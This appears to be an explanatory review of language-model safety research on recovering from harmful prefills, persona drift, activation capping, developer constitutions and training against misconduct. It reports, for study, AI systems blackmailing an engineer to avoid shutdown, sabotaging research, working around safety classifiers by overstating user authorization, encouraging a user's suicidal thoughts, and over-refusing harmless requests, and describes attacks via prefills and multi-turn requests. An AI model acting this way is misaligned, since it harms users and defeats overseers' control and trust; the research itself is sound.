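Ordinary reinforcement learning again seems to produce shallow alignment. It did nearly as well as RECAP on plain harmful requests, but much worse when the reasoning started badly or the request was disguised. RECAP also avoided the rise in over-refusal. A second model, with 14 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern in safety but no difference in over-refusal. Another language model scored the answers, but human raters who read 250 of them found nearly the same gap, rating 92.8% safe after RECAP and 82.0% safe after ordinary training.

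Two results suggest that the model learned more than how to detect where someone else's reasoning ends and its own begins. A model that had learned only this should change course right after that point, but 69% of the first signs of reconsidering came after the first quarter of the model's own reasoning. Even without planted reasoning, the model reconsidered in 74.2% of replies to disguised requests, compared with 43.9% after ordinary training.

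Replacing the reasoning entirely, so that the model had to go straight to its answer, lowered safety only to 98.1%. Ordinary training gave 70.3%. At least in this case, the model did not need to reason its way out of the harmful answer to give a safe one.

The model was less safe when every harmful request in training came with a flawed start than when half of them did, because it never practiced starting well. Good starts were worse than none, since the model could earn its reward by following them without having to recover from anything. Flawed starts of 700 words were less effective than those of 500. Peng and colleagues think the model came to rely too much on the long starts. Another possible reason is that fewer continuations recovered from them, leaving the model less to learn from.

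RECAP rewards only the final answer, so a model could write out dangerous details in its reasoning and still earn full reward by refusing at the end. That matters if users can read the reasoning. It would also be useful to know whether a model trained this way still benefits as much from a stronger model's good reasoning.

### Taking back part of a reply

The backtracking column refers to the method from *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), which trains a model so that it can produce a special token meaning "start again" and then write a new reply. RECAP did better on every test in the table, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two ideas, because the methods also use different kinds of training. Backtracking learns from example replies and from pairs of better and worse replies. It did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning even on plain harmful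 requests, where recovering from a bad start should matter least.

Starting over is also wasteful if, for example, a model has written several pages of correct code and then one offensive comment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) train models to take back only the harmful part. The model produces a token that names the type of problem and another that gives the number of tokens to delete. It then continues from the point before the problem.

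The deletion command removes the harmful passage only from what the user sees. Like the fresh header, it changes what should come next but leaves the passage in the model's context, so the model has to write a safe continuation while still conditioning on harmful text.

During training, another language model judges each reply. A reply that is safe from the start or made safe by a correction scores +1. A harmful reply with no attempt at correction scores −1, a failed correction scores −0.2, and an unnecessary correction scores −0.5.

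This training reduced the share of harmful requests from real conversations that several sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 complied with from 24–28% to 1–2%. When an attack placed harmful material in the middle of a reply, the rate fell from 68–81% to 3–7%. Scores on four standard exams hardly changed, though these exams do not measure over-refusal.

Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also makes the models less likely to write harmful text in the first place, but their follow-up test gives this only limited support. When they prevented a trained model from using the deletion command, its harmful-compliance rate rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the original model's 24%. When they blocked the command only in the middle of replies, the rate was 7%. Most of the protection therefore came from deleting harmful text, which makes sense because a corrected reply earns as high a reward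 as one that never needed correcting. The software that deletes the text must work reliably and hold back enough of the reply that users don't read the harmful part before it is deleted.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

The flawed starts in RECAP are written before training begins, usually by another model. They may be quite different from the mistakes the model makes in practice, which change as it learns. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore collects bad starts from the model during training. A guard model reads the reasoning token by token and flags the point where it becomes unsafe. The software cuts the reasoning there and stores it, and the model later has to continue from that point. The store holds only the 256 most recent cases, so they reflect the model's current mistakes.

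To compare methods, the researchers took unsafe reasoning that models had produced in response to disguised harmful requests and used excerpts of different lengths as starting text. The table shows how often the final answer was safe.

| Training | Llama 8B, first 50 tokens | Llama 8B, all the unsafe reasoning | Qwen3-8B, first 50 tokens | Qwen3-8B, all the unsafe reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
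| None | 17.9% | 13.0% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.8% | 22.0% | 56.6% | 40.6% |
| RECAP, reproduced | 72.4% | 40.7% | 60.4% | 40.6% |
| Self-ReSET | 82.1% | 63.4% | 87.7% | 81.1% |

RECAP's results here are far below the 98.7% that Peng and colleagues reported, but the two are not directly comparable. The earlier test used plain harmful requests, while this one used disguised requests and only cases where a model's reasoning had already gone wrong. RECAP's code was also not yet available, so *Self-ReSET* tested its own version, built with a different reward and different training data. The results show that RECAP's near-perfect recovery does not extend to every kind of bad start, but they do not show how much of the difference is due to the harder test.

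On Qwen3-8B, the reproduced RECAP was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning once the unsafe reasoning was long. *Self-ReSET* attributes such results to training from a fixed set of flawed reasoning that doesn't match the model's own mistakes. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because RECAP also did worse than Self-ReSET on the model that had produced the flawed reasoning. That was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, so RECAP trained it on its own mistakes, at least as they were before this training. After 50 tokens of unsafe reasoning, it recovered 38.9% of the time with RECAP and 74.8% with Self-ReSET. Self-ReSET's advantage may come from updating the mistakes as the model trains, or from cutting the reasoning where it first turns unsafe instead of at a fixed length.

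Self-ReSET did not greatly increase over-refusal. Qwen3-8B answered 96.4% of harmless XSTest requests, down from 98.8% before training, and the Llama model answered slightly more of them than before. Math scores stayed about the same.

Self-ReSET was less effective in one test where the planted reasoning was subtler and made the harmful request seem less serious step by step. The Llama model trained with it gave a safe answer only 37% of the time, and the smaller Qwen model 23.5%. With the reproduced RECAP, the rates were 10.5% for Llama and 2.0% for Qwen. A model can't recover from a mistake it doesn't detect, and the guard model may not detect it either. Judged against GPT-4o, the guard was right about 94% of the passages it flagged but missed about a third of the unsafe ones. The model may therefore get little practice at recovering from the harmful reasoning that is hardest to detect.

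### Prefill and misconduct in deployed models

A company that hosts a model can prevent harmful prefills by not accepting any, but developers would then lose a simple way to control format. Peng and colleagues cite a 2025 page of Anthropic's documentation that recommended prefill for this purpose. Developers could still ask for a format in the instructions, but the model may not follow them, whereas a prefilled opening bracket is already in the reply.

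Refusing prefill also helps only when someone else writes the bad start. A disguised request can still get the model to write one itself, and an agent can still take a wrong step early in a long task. In those cases, the model's chance of recovering once something has gone wrong, which is the second factor in the formula above, still matters.

Overall rates of misconduct do not measure this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports rare cases, found by monitoring use by Anthropic staff, in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and a few similar incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

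That rate is low, but it combines how often misconduct starts with how often it continues. A model that almost never goes wrong but always persists when it does could have the same rate as one that goes wrong more often but usually corrects itself. The card's summary also reports that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful multi-turn conversations about as well as Mythos 5, and that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the results. These findings are closer to the question, but a user who keeps making harmful requests is different from a model that has already done something wrong.

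To measure continuation directly, a tester has to start from a conversation in which the misconduct has already happened. The obvious way is to write the earlier turns by hand, but a model might notice that something is off, suspect a test, and behave better or just differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures on this kind of awareness in the later Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavior audit, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The share was 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

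Self-ReSET's method of collecting training data suggests a better test. Testers could wait until a model misbehaves on its own, save the conversation at that point and sample many continuations from it. The model would then have written its own earlier turns, so there would be no inserted text for it to detect. But if a model misbehaves in fewer than one output in 10,000, testers would need a great many conversations to collect enough of these starting points.

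## Can a model play a character without adopting its conduct?

A cruel persona can lead a model into harmful behavior, much as a bad first sentence in the model's own response can, because the most probable next line for a cruel character is another cruel one. But a user who asks for a cruel character usually wants the character to say cruel things.

Suppose a novelist asks a model to speak as Marlow, a con man in her book, and then writes, "I've saved $5,000, Marlow. What should I do with it?" In one reply, Marlow leans across a café table and offers her a share in a vineyard, and his story about the harvest contains an inconsistency that readers can notice. In another, the model tells the novelist to move her real savings into an investment scheme today and not to mention it to her bank. The first reply portrays a con man and the second treats the user as one would, though much of their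 wording could be the same.

### How well models play villains

A model can also fail the novelist by playing Marlow badly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this on 800 characters from fiction, with 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Each model received a character profile and a scene, along with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Other language models then looked for inconsistencies with the character and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was:

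S = 5 − 0.5·D − 0.1·D_m + 0.15·T

D is the sum of the ratings, D_m is the highest single rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. Including T compensates for the greater room for error in longer scenes. A character who speaks ten times, with one lapse rated 3 and another rated 2, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 1.5 = 3.7.

Models scored an average of 3.21 when playing paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between flawed but good people and egoists, so the models seem to have had as much trouble with selfishness as with malice. Skill at ordinary conversation did not predict skill at playing villains. GLM-4.6 played villains best, with a score of 2.96, but ranked tenth on Arena, a public chatbot leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning shared first place on Arena but came 14th of 18 for villains. Letting models reason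 before they answered did not help.

Some of the weaker portrayals made villains less cunning but more abusive. In one scene between two scheming rulers, GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 had the pair shout insults and make physical threats.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. This is plausible, but they did not compare the same model before and after such training. Their breakdown by trait supports the explanation only modestly, since loyal paragons lost about as many points on average as manipulative villains.

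*ANIMASK* (2026) found a similar limit in longer stories. It replayed forty books and scripts with six models playing the characters. The characters remained recognizable, but the stories moved away from the originals because each model's default behavior restricted what its characters did. So a model can often keep a character's voice without adopting the character's conduct. It may do so even when the conduct would have stayed inside the story, which is a drawback for novelists.

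### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when it takes on a character. The study covered 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

For each character, they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 replies per character. Another model judged whether each reply was fully in character, somewhat in character (it still identified itself as an AI, for example) or not in character at all. The researchers discarded replies that did not express the character and averaged the activations over the tokens of the rest. They did the same for replies the model gave as itself, and then subtracted:

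v = (average activations as the default assistant) − (average activations fully in character)

The result, v, is the Assistant Axis. A reply's projection onto the axis measures how far its activations point in this direction, so a high value means the model is close to its default persona.

A similar axis appears without this subtraction, as the direction along which the characters differed most from one another. In all three models, it had bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other, with the default assistant close to the consultants.

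Steering along the axis changed how fully the models took on a role. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they also steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Very strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

The researchers also tried 1,100 prompts that assigned a harmful character and then asked a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering toward the assistant end reduced harmful answers considerably, mostly by making the models redirect the conversation rather than refuse. For example, Llama had an eco-extremist suggest boycotts instead of sabotage, which is safer but doesn't help a novelist who needs the character to remain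 an extremist.

However, the axis does not measure harm. In another test, Lu and colleagues assigned a character in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. Replies near the assistant end rarely led to harmful answers, but distance from that end correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. There is also no obvious way to tell from the axis whether a demon is tormenting another character or the user.

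### Persona drift

A model can move away from its default persona without anyone assigning it a new one, which researchers call persona drift. Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Coding and writing mostly kept the models near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them well away from it. (Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular voices.)

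In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were discovering a new kind of AI consciousness. Qwen responded cautiously at first, but later, when the user mentioned that their family was worried, it called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another conversation, Llama became a distressed user's close companion and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

Drift appears to come more from the user's latest message than from a gradual slide as text accumulates. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Therapy-like conversations may therefore cause drift largely because each message is intimate, although earlier replies also influence what users write next.

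Ordinary questions can bring a model back from a character it was told to play. Qwen, told to play a broker of inside information, gave unethical advice for several turns. It then returned to its usual range after a series of requests for explanations, and it refused the next harmful request, about a fake passport, in half of the trials.

Assigned characters can fade too. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Li, Liu, Bashkansky and colleagues that models depart from their instructions within as few as eight rounds of conversation. A model playing a con man for a novelist may therefore start to sound like a polite assistant halfway through a chapter, and a model told to be a polite assistant may drift out of that role while talking with a distressed user.

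Some models drift from their usual manner even during coding work. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions of real work with AI agents, mostly in software. At various points, they copied the context and used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as its favorite programming language. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length. One long session shifted 17 of 23 models by at least 0.30 points on a 0-to-3 scale of how closely they kept to their usual manner. A model that would normally deny having preferences might now choose Python. The shift usually appeared early and did not keep growing. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

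This does not contradict the results from Lu and colleagues, who measured activations in much shorter conversations. It also matters less for safety than it may sound, because naming a favorite language harms nobody. The size of the effect is uncertain, and scores from five judge models conflicted on whether the average shift over the full collection was in the expected direction. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly every model, but repeating the task's instructions worked just as well, so the reminder probably doesn't target drift specifically.

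### Changes in beliefs

Long contexts can affect a model's opinions as well as its manner. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that filled the context but involved no persona, and then asked the question again.

In one task, two models debated moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures before answering political questions. The researchers also tested the model's actions by having it choose between tools, each of which implied a position. The table shows how often the answer or action changed.

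| Model | Stated belief, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated belief, after reading | Action, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |

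GPT-5's stated beliefs changed 72.7% of the time when another model tried to persuade it with facts and evidence. Stated beliefs tended to change in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A user who checks only a model's stated beliefs could therefore miss later changes in its actions.

A model may be right to change its answer after a debate, since ignoring good arguments would be a poor use of context. The safety requests were ones that two models had disagreed on, so some changes may have been from complying to refusing. The effect of reading is more worrying because nobody had asked the model to adopt the author's views. Liu and colleagues found that harmful advice presented as documents rarely changed Gemini's conduct, but documents may still influence a model's opinions. Some of the smaller changes could be normal variation between two answers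 to the same question.

### OpenAI on long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025) is the most direct statement from a company about this problem. It was published after cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. The statement includes no failure rate and does not establish whether persona drift is the cause.

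OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that an update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI said the updated model was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations.

OpenAI later tried adding to the context instead of removing text from it, giving GPT-5.5 Instant short summaries of safety-related information to help it recognize risks that become clear only over time. In tests, OpenAI's measure of safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies generated with and without the summaries.

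### How activation capping works

Lu and colleagues propose a remedy that acts on the model's activations, which they call activation capping. As the model processes each token, software measures the projection of its activations, h, on the Assistant Axis. If the projection is at or above a threshold, τ, the software changes nothing. If it is lower, the software adds just enough of the axis to bring it back up to τ:

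h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection, and v is scaled to length 1. Suppose τ is 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so h stays the same. If the projection is 7, the minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, so the software adds 3v and the projection becomes 10. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum for the projection and no maximum, so it doesn't limit how much the model can resemble the assistant.

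Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to the activations, and in Bigelow and colleagues' formula a long enough series of demonstrations can outweigh it. Capping adds whatever is needed to keep the activations from falling below the floor in this direction, however long the context is. The context may still influence the model in other directions.

Capping a single layer was not enough to be useful. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the floor near the default assistant's average projection.

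With these settings, the rate of harmful answers to the 1,100 prompts fell by nearly 60%, according to the paper. Anthropic's web summary of the same research gives roughly 50%, so secondary reports differ. Both figures are relative reductions, so if a model gave harmful answers 70% of the time, a 60% reduction would still leave 28%.

Performance did not fall overall on four tests of following instructions, general knowledge, grade-school math and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the settings using these tests and the harmful prompts, so the results may be slightly optimistic. They also reran the troubling conversations with the same user messages. The capped Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and the capped Llama recognized signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. These are individual cases, and Lu and colleagues do not claim the new replies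 were ideal.

Capping also leaves some changes in a model untouched. *Social Priors* (2026) applied the released settings to versions of Qwen that had learned different beliefs about AI users through fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had moved all of these models away from the assistant end of the axis, but capping did not change how strongly they endorsed the beliefs.

### What capping does to role-play

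Lu and colleagues did not measure whether capped models can still play characters well, since none of their four tests involves role-play. The closest evidence is the conversation in which the capped Qwen still accepted the role of a broker of inside information, but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A safe role-playing model would need to do both, but this is only one conversation, and nobody scored how convincing the broker was.

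There is good reason to expect some loss. The axis points from the average character toward the default assistant, so the average character must have a lower projection than the assistant. A floor at the assistant's average will therefore alter most full role-play, whether the character is an angel or a demon. (The paper places the floor at the 25th percentile of all projections, which sounds low. But *Social Priors* describes the released settings as using a direction that points away from the assistant, so the percentile probably counts down from the assistant's end. In that case, about three quarters of the replies, nearly all of them role-play, would fall below the floor.)

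The 800 characters that Yi and colleagues used would make a good test of how capping affects role-play. If capped models scored lower on villains but not on paragons, capping would add to the weakness at playing villains that they found. If scores fell equally for both, capping would weaken role-play in general. Testers would also need conversations in which the user stops writing fiction and asks for real advice, because a capped model could keep its villain score and still treat the user as the villain would.

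### Does a fixed range enforce one personality?

Capping acts only when a model leaves a fixed range, and Anthropic describes it in its summary as a light-touch method that leaves most behavior alone. This responds to the concern that a company using it seems to be choosing one personality for everyone, when people want different things from a model.

The reply is weaker than it sounds because the floor is near the assistant's average rather than at the bottom of its normal range. If ordinary responses are spread evenly around the average, about half fall below the floor, so capping changes them too, though often only slightly. A lower floor would interfere less, but the researchers found that it gave a worse balance between safety and capabilities.

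However, capping restricts only one direction. Lu and colleagues needed between four and 19 directions to account for 70% of the variation among characters, so a capped model can presumably still be blunt or warm, formal or casual. The objection is right that capping makes a model more like the default assistant, but "one personality" overstates the effect.

The normal range may also depend on language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed a similar direction in many languages and compared each with the English one. Similarity averaged 0.918 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.713 for those with little, where 1 means the same direction. A floor based on English conversations may therefore suit some users poorly, though confirming this would require testing capping in those languages.

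A company could also vary the floor by product, setting it high for a general assistant and low for an app that writes fiction. This would help the novelist, but someone in distress may confide in a fictional companion because it is not a general assistant. The floor would then be too low when that person stopped playing and asked for help. To avoid this, the system has to detect that the conversation is no longer fiction, which takes the kind of judgment a constitution is meant to instill.

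## Can trained judgment tell good context from bad?

Developers hope that a model with good values and judgment can detect when a novelist has stopped writing fiction and wants advice about her real savings, which a floor on the model's activations cannot do. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec both ask for such judgment and combine it with fixed rules.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

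Most of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains what Claude should weigh in its decisions and why. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rule Anthropic might have given it, and to find the best action where such a rule would fail.

One of Anthropic's reasons is its prediction that teaching a model a narrow behavior can change the model's general character. In its example, Claude is trained to follow a rule of always recommending professional help when someone brings up an emotional subject, even when this doesn't help the person. Claude might then learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

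Businesses that build on Claude can give it a different name and personality. Anthropic compares Claude to a good actor, who chooses parts ethically and keeps the same values in all of them. So Claude can play a con man named Marlow, but a business cannot use a persona to make Claude abandon its principles or work against its users. Anthropic also wants Claude to resist pressure on its values, whether it comes through role-play, hypothetical questions or persistence.

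When Claude declines part of a task, it should say so instead of quietly doing a worse job. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes Anthropic's phrase for this stance, "transparent conscientious objector".

Anthropic still relies on rules for the most serious cases, such as requests for help building a weapon that could kill many people. It calls these rules hard constraints, and no instruction or argument can lift them. Claude can acknowledge that an argument for breaking one is interesting and still refuse. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says such rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated.

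Anthropic also favors firm commitments where a model's judgment may not be robust enough, or where not having them would encourage manipulation. Here Anthropic concedes a point to critics of relying on judgment, because people have more reason to argue with a model if arguing can work.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The Model Spec that OpenAI released on October 29, 2026 centers on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the first the foundation. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

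The values supplement a system of rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which predates the revision, explains how the rules differ in strength. No user or developer can override the hard rules, which mostly forbid conduct that could contribute to a catastrophe or direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the ranking of instructions. The other rules are defaults. Context alone can change a default about tone or format, but only an explicit instruction can change a default such as truthfulness.

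This rule effectively governs how much earlier text should influence a reply. A model may reply casually after twenty casual messages, but it should not answer falsely because the previous twenty answers were false. The rule also gives a sensible result for the novelist. By asking for a con man, she explicitly permits lies inside the story, but not lies to her about her savings.

Mowshowitz reports that the October revision left OpenAI's red lines in place and added several pages on context. A model should use a person's history and saved memories to adjust its replies, but should not overgeneralize from them, let them override the details of the current request, or reveal private information. Under another rule, which has the highest level of authority, the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed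 otherwise. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a further section that requires the model to accept correction and shutdown and not to evade monitoring.

OpenAI gives several reasons for keeping explicit rules as models improve. A model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows a user's full situation or what other safeguards exist. Intelligence also does not determine which tradeoffs to make when people disagree about values. Finally, the public can examine and dispute a written rule more easily than a model's private judgment. For similar reasons, OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative.

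OpenAI therefore wants the model to use judgment mainly to work out what people intend, and to warn them of consequences without deciding for them. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider whether it should take part at all.

Mowshowitz criticizes many of the examples in the new Model Spec because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, so they teach little about hard cases. This matters especially for context, where the hard cases are conversations that look alike but call for different responses.

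Neither document is evidence that a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

### Teaching a model why

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested which kinds of training carry over to new situations. They started from a known failure of the Claude 4 models, which sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios that gave them a goal, software tools and an opportunity for misconduct. In one scenario, the models could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In another they could sabotage research, and in a third they could frame someone for a crime.

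The researchers mostly blame gaps in safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of chats without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories about AI usually go. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, though the rate was still quite high under its own name.

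This looks like the familiar problem of a model continuing its context, except that the prompt contained no examples of an AI behaving badly. Resembling the kind of text in which an AI behaves badly was enough.

To reduce misconduct, the researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

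They then generated the replies with an added instruction, such as one to be open about uncertainty, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training. These replies contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on them worked much better.

The most efficient data instead consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma, for instance because breaking a rule would help them reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant uses no tools and has no temptation of its own. The table shows Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across the three scenarios after each kind of training.

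| Further training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | | 19% |

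As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and revised the reply to match it. Without this step, the training had little effect. This is good evidence that the content of the advice mattered, since the conversations covered the same dilemmas either way.

One scenario gave the AI the goal of serving American interests. Before the training, a model could reason that blackmail was necessary because shutdown would end its service. In a sample of reasoning from after the training, the model still used the goal in its context, but interpreted it as one to pursue by legitimate means. It considered five options and accepted the shutdown.

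Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which tests for many kinds of misconduct in situations unlike the three scenarios. Training on scenarios similar to those three did not reduce misconduct on this assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score.

One likely explanation is that a model can do well on the similar scenarios in more than one way. It might learn to respect the people who oversee it, or only that an assistant in such stories turns down the tempting option. Both lessons fit the training examples and give a low rate on the test, but only the first helps elsewhere. Training on the test also makes the test less useful for detecting the underlying problem. Advice to a user looks nothing like the test, so a model that learned only to recognize such stories would have gained nothing from it.

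Anthropic's released models fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the test, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from the test it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. The models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

### Documents and stories about good conduct

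If a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, a developer can also change what it learned there. Kutasov and colleagues took a model that had not yet had any training as an assistant and trained it on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave it ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model that skipped the documents and stories. (These figures are for one scenario and a different starting point, so they do not belong in the table above.)

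The researchers also rewrote documents as conversations in which a user asks the assistant about its values and it answers. Models retained the constitution better from the original documents. One proposed explanation is that models get most of their knowledge from documents, whereas a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts about itself may teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

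About 12,000 of the stories narrated a character's thoughts and feelings as it set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although none of them was about blackmail. The researchers do not know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

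The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning on a small Claude model, which rules out the worry that further training would quickly erase the values.

The researchers also tried a simpler change, adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to standard training on harmful requests without changing the requests themselves. Some of the prompts described a situation in which helping would supposedly be acceptable, which is close to direct practice at resisting a misleading context. The model never needed the tools, but its behavior in the three scenarios improved slightly faster.

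After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that the values attach to a character as well as to the model. Together with the effect of changing the AI's name, these results give reason to doubt that a model brings all of Claude's values to every persona, as Anthropic's comparison with an actor requires.

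The favorable results also come from a few scenarios and one broader assessment, mainly with older and smaller models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss some misconduct. These results do not establish that the same methods have given current models reliable judgment in every context.

A model may stop acting on its values because the context is unlike the ones in which it learned them, even if the context contains no argument against those values.

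### Deciding before replying

Training can also teach a model when to use its judgment. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns, so that no single message looks alarming. By the last turn, a cooperative opening to the model's reply seems natural, and once the model has begun that way, it is unlikely to refuse.

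The method uses the weakness of shallow alignment as a defense. If the first words of a reply largely determine the rest, the model should decide about safety first. At each turn, the model writes one line about the user's underlying intent and any harm the reply could do, then a line with the decision COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply.

Reinforcement learning trains the decision. Half of the training conversations grow out of harmful requests and half are ordinary dialogues, so the correct decision is known in advance. The reward is:

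reward = 1 if the final decision is correct and a reply follows it; otherwise 0

Without the second condition, the model could learn to write its decision and then stop. Only the last turn counts toward the reward, since the earlier ones are usually harmless. When Ma and colleagues spread the reward over every turn instead, the model became less safe, because easy turns dominated the training.

The table shows results on five sets of multi-turn attacks, three of which came from sources not used in training. "Prompt only" means the model received instructions to use the format but no training. XSB is a second set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

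| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Prompt only | Trained | Qwen3-8B, original | Prompt only | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five sets | 59.9% | 66.3% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 71.8% | 93.4% |
| Safe replies to attacks written by people | 38.0% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 46.9% | 75.2% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 10.0% | 8.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 14.8% | 26.4% |
| Harmless XSB requests refused | 30.0% | 33.8% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 37.9% | 56.8% |
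| Quality of ordinary conversation (1 to 10) | 6.20 | 5.61 | 5.86 | 6.08 | 7.33 | 7.36 |

The gain in safety is large, and it held up when Ma and colleagues used other models as judges. But human-written attacks still succeeded about 41% of the time on Llama and 25% on Qwen.

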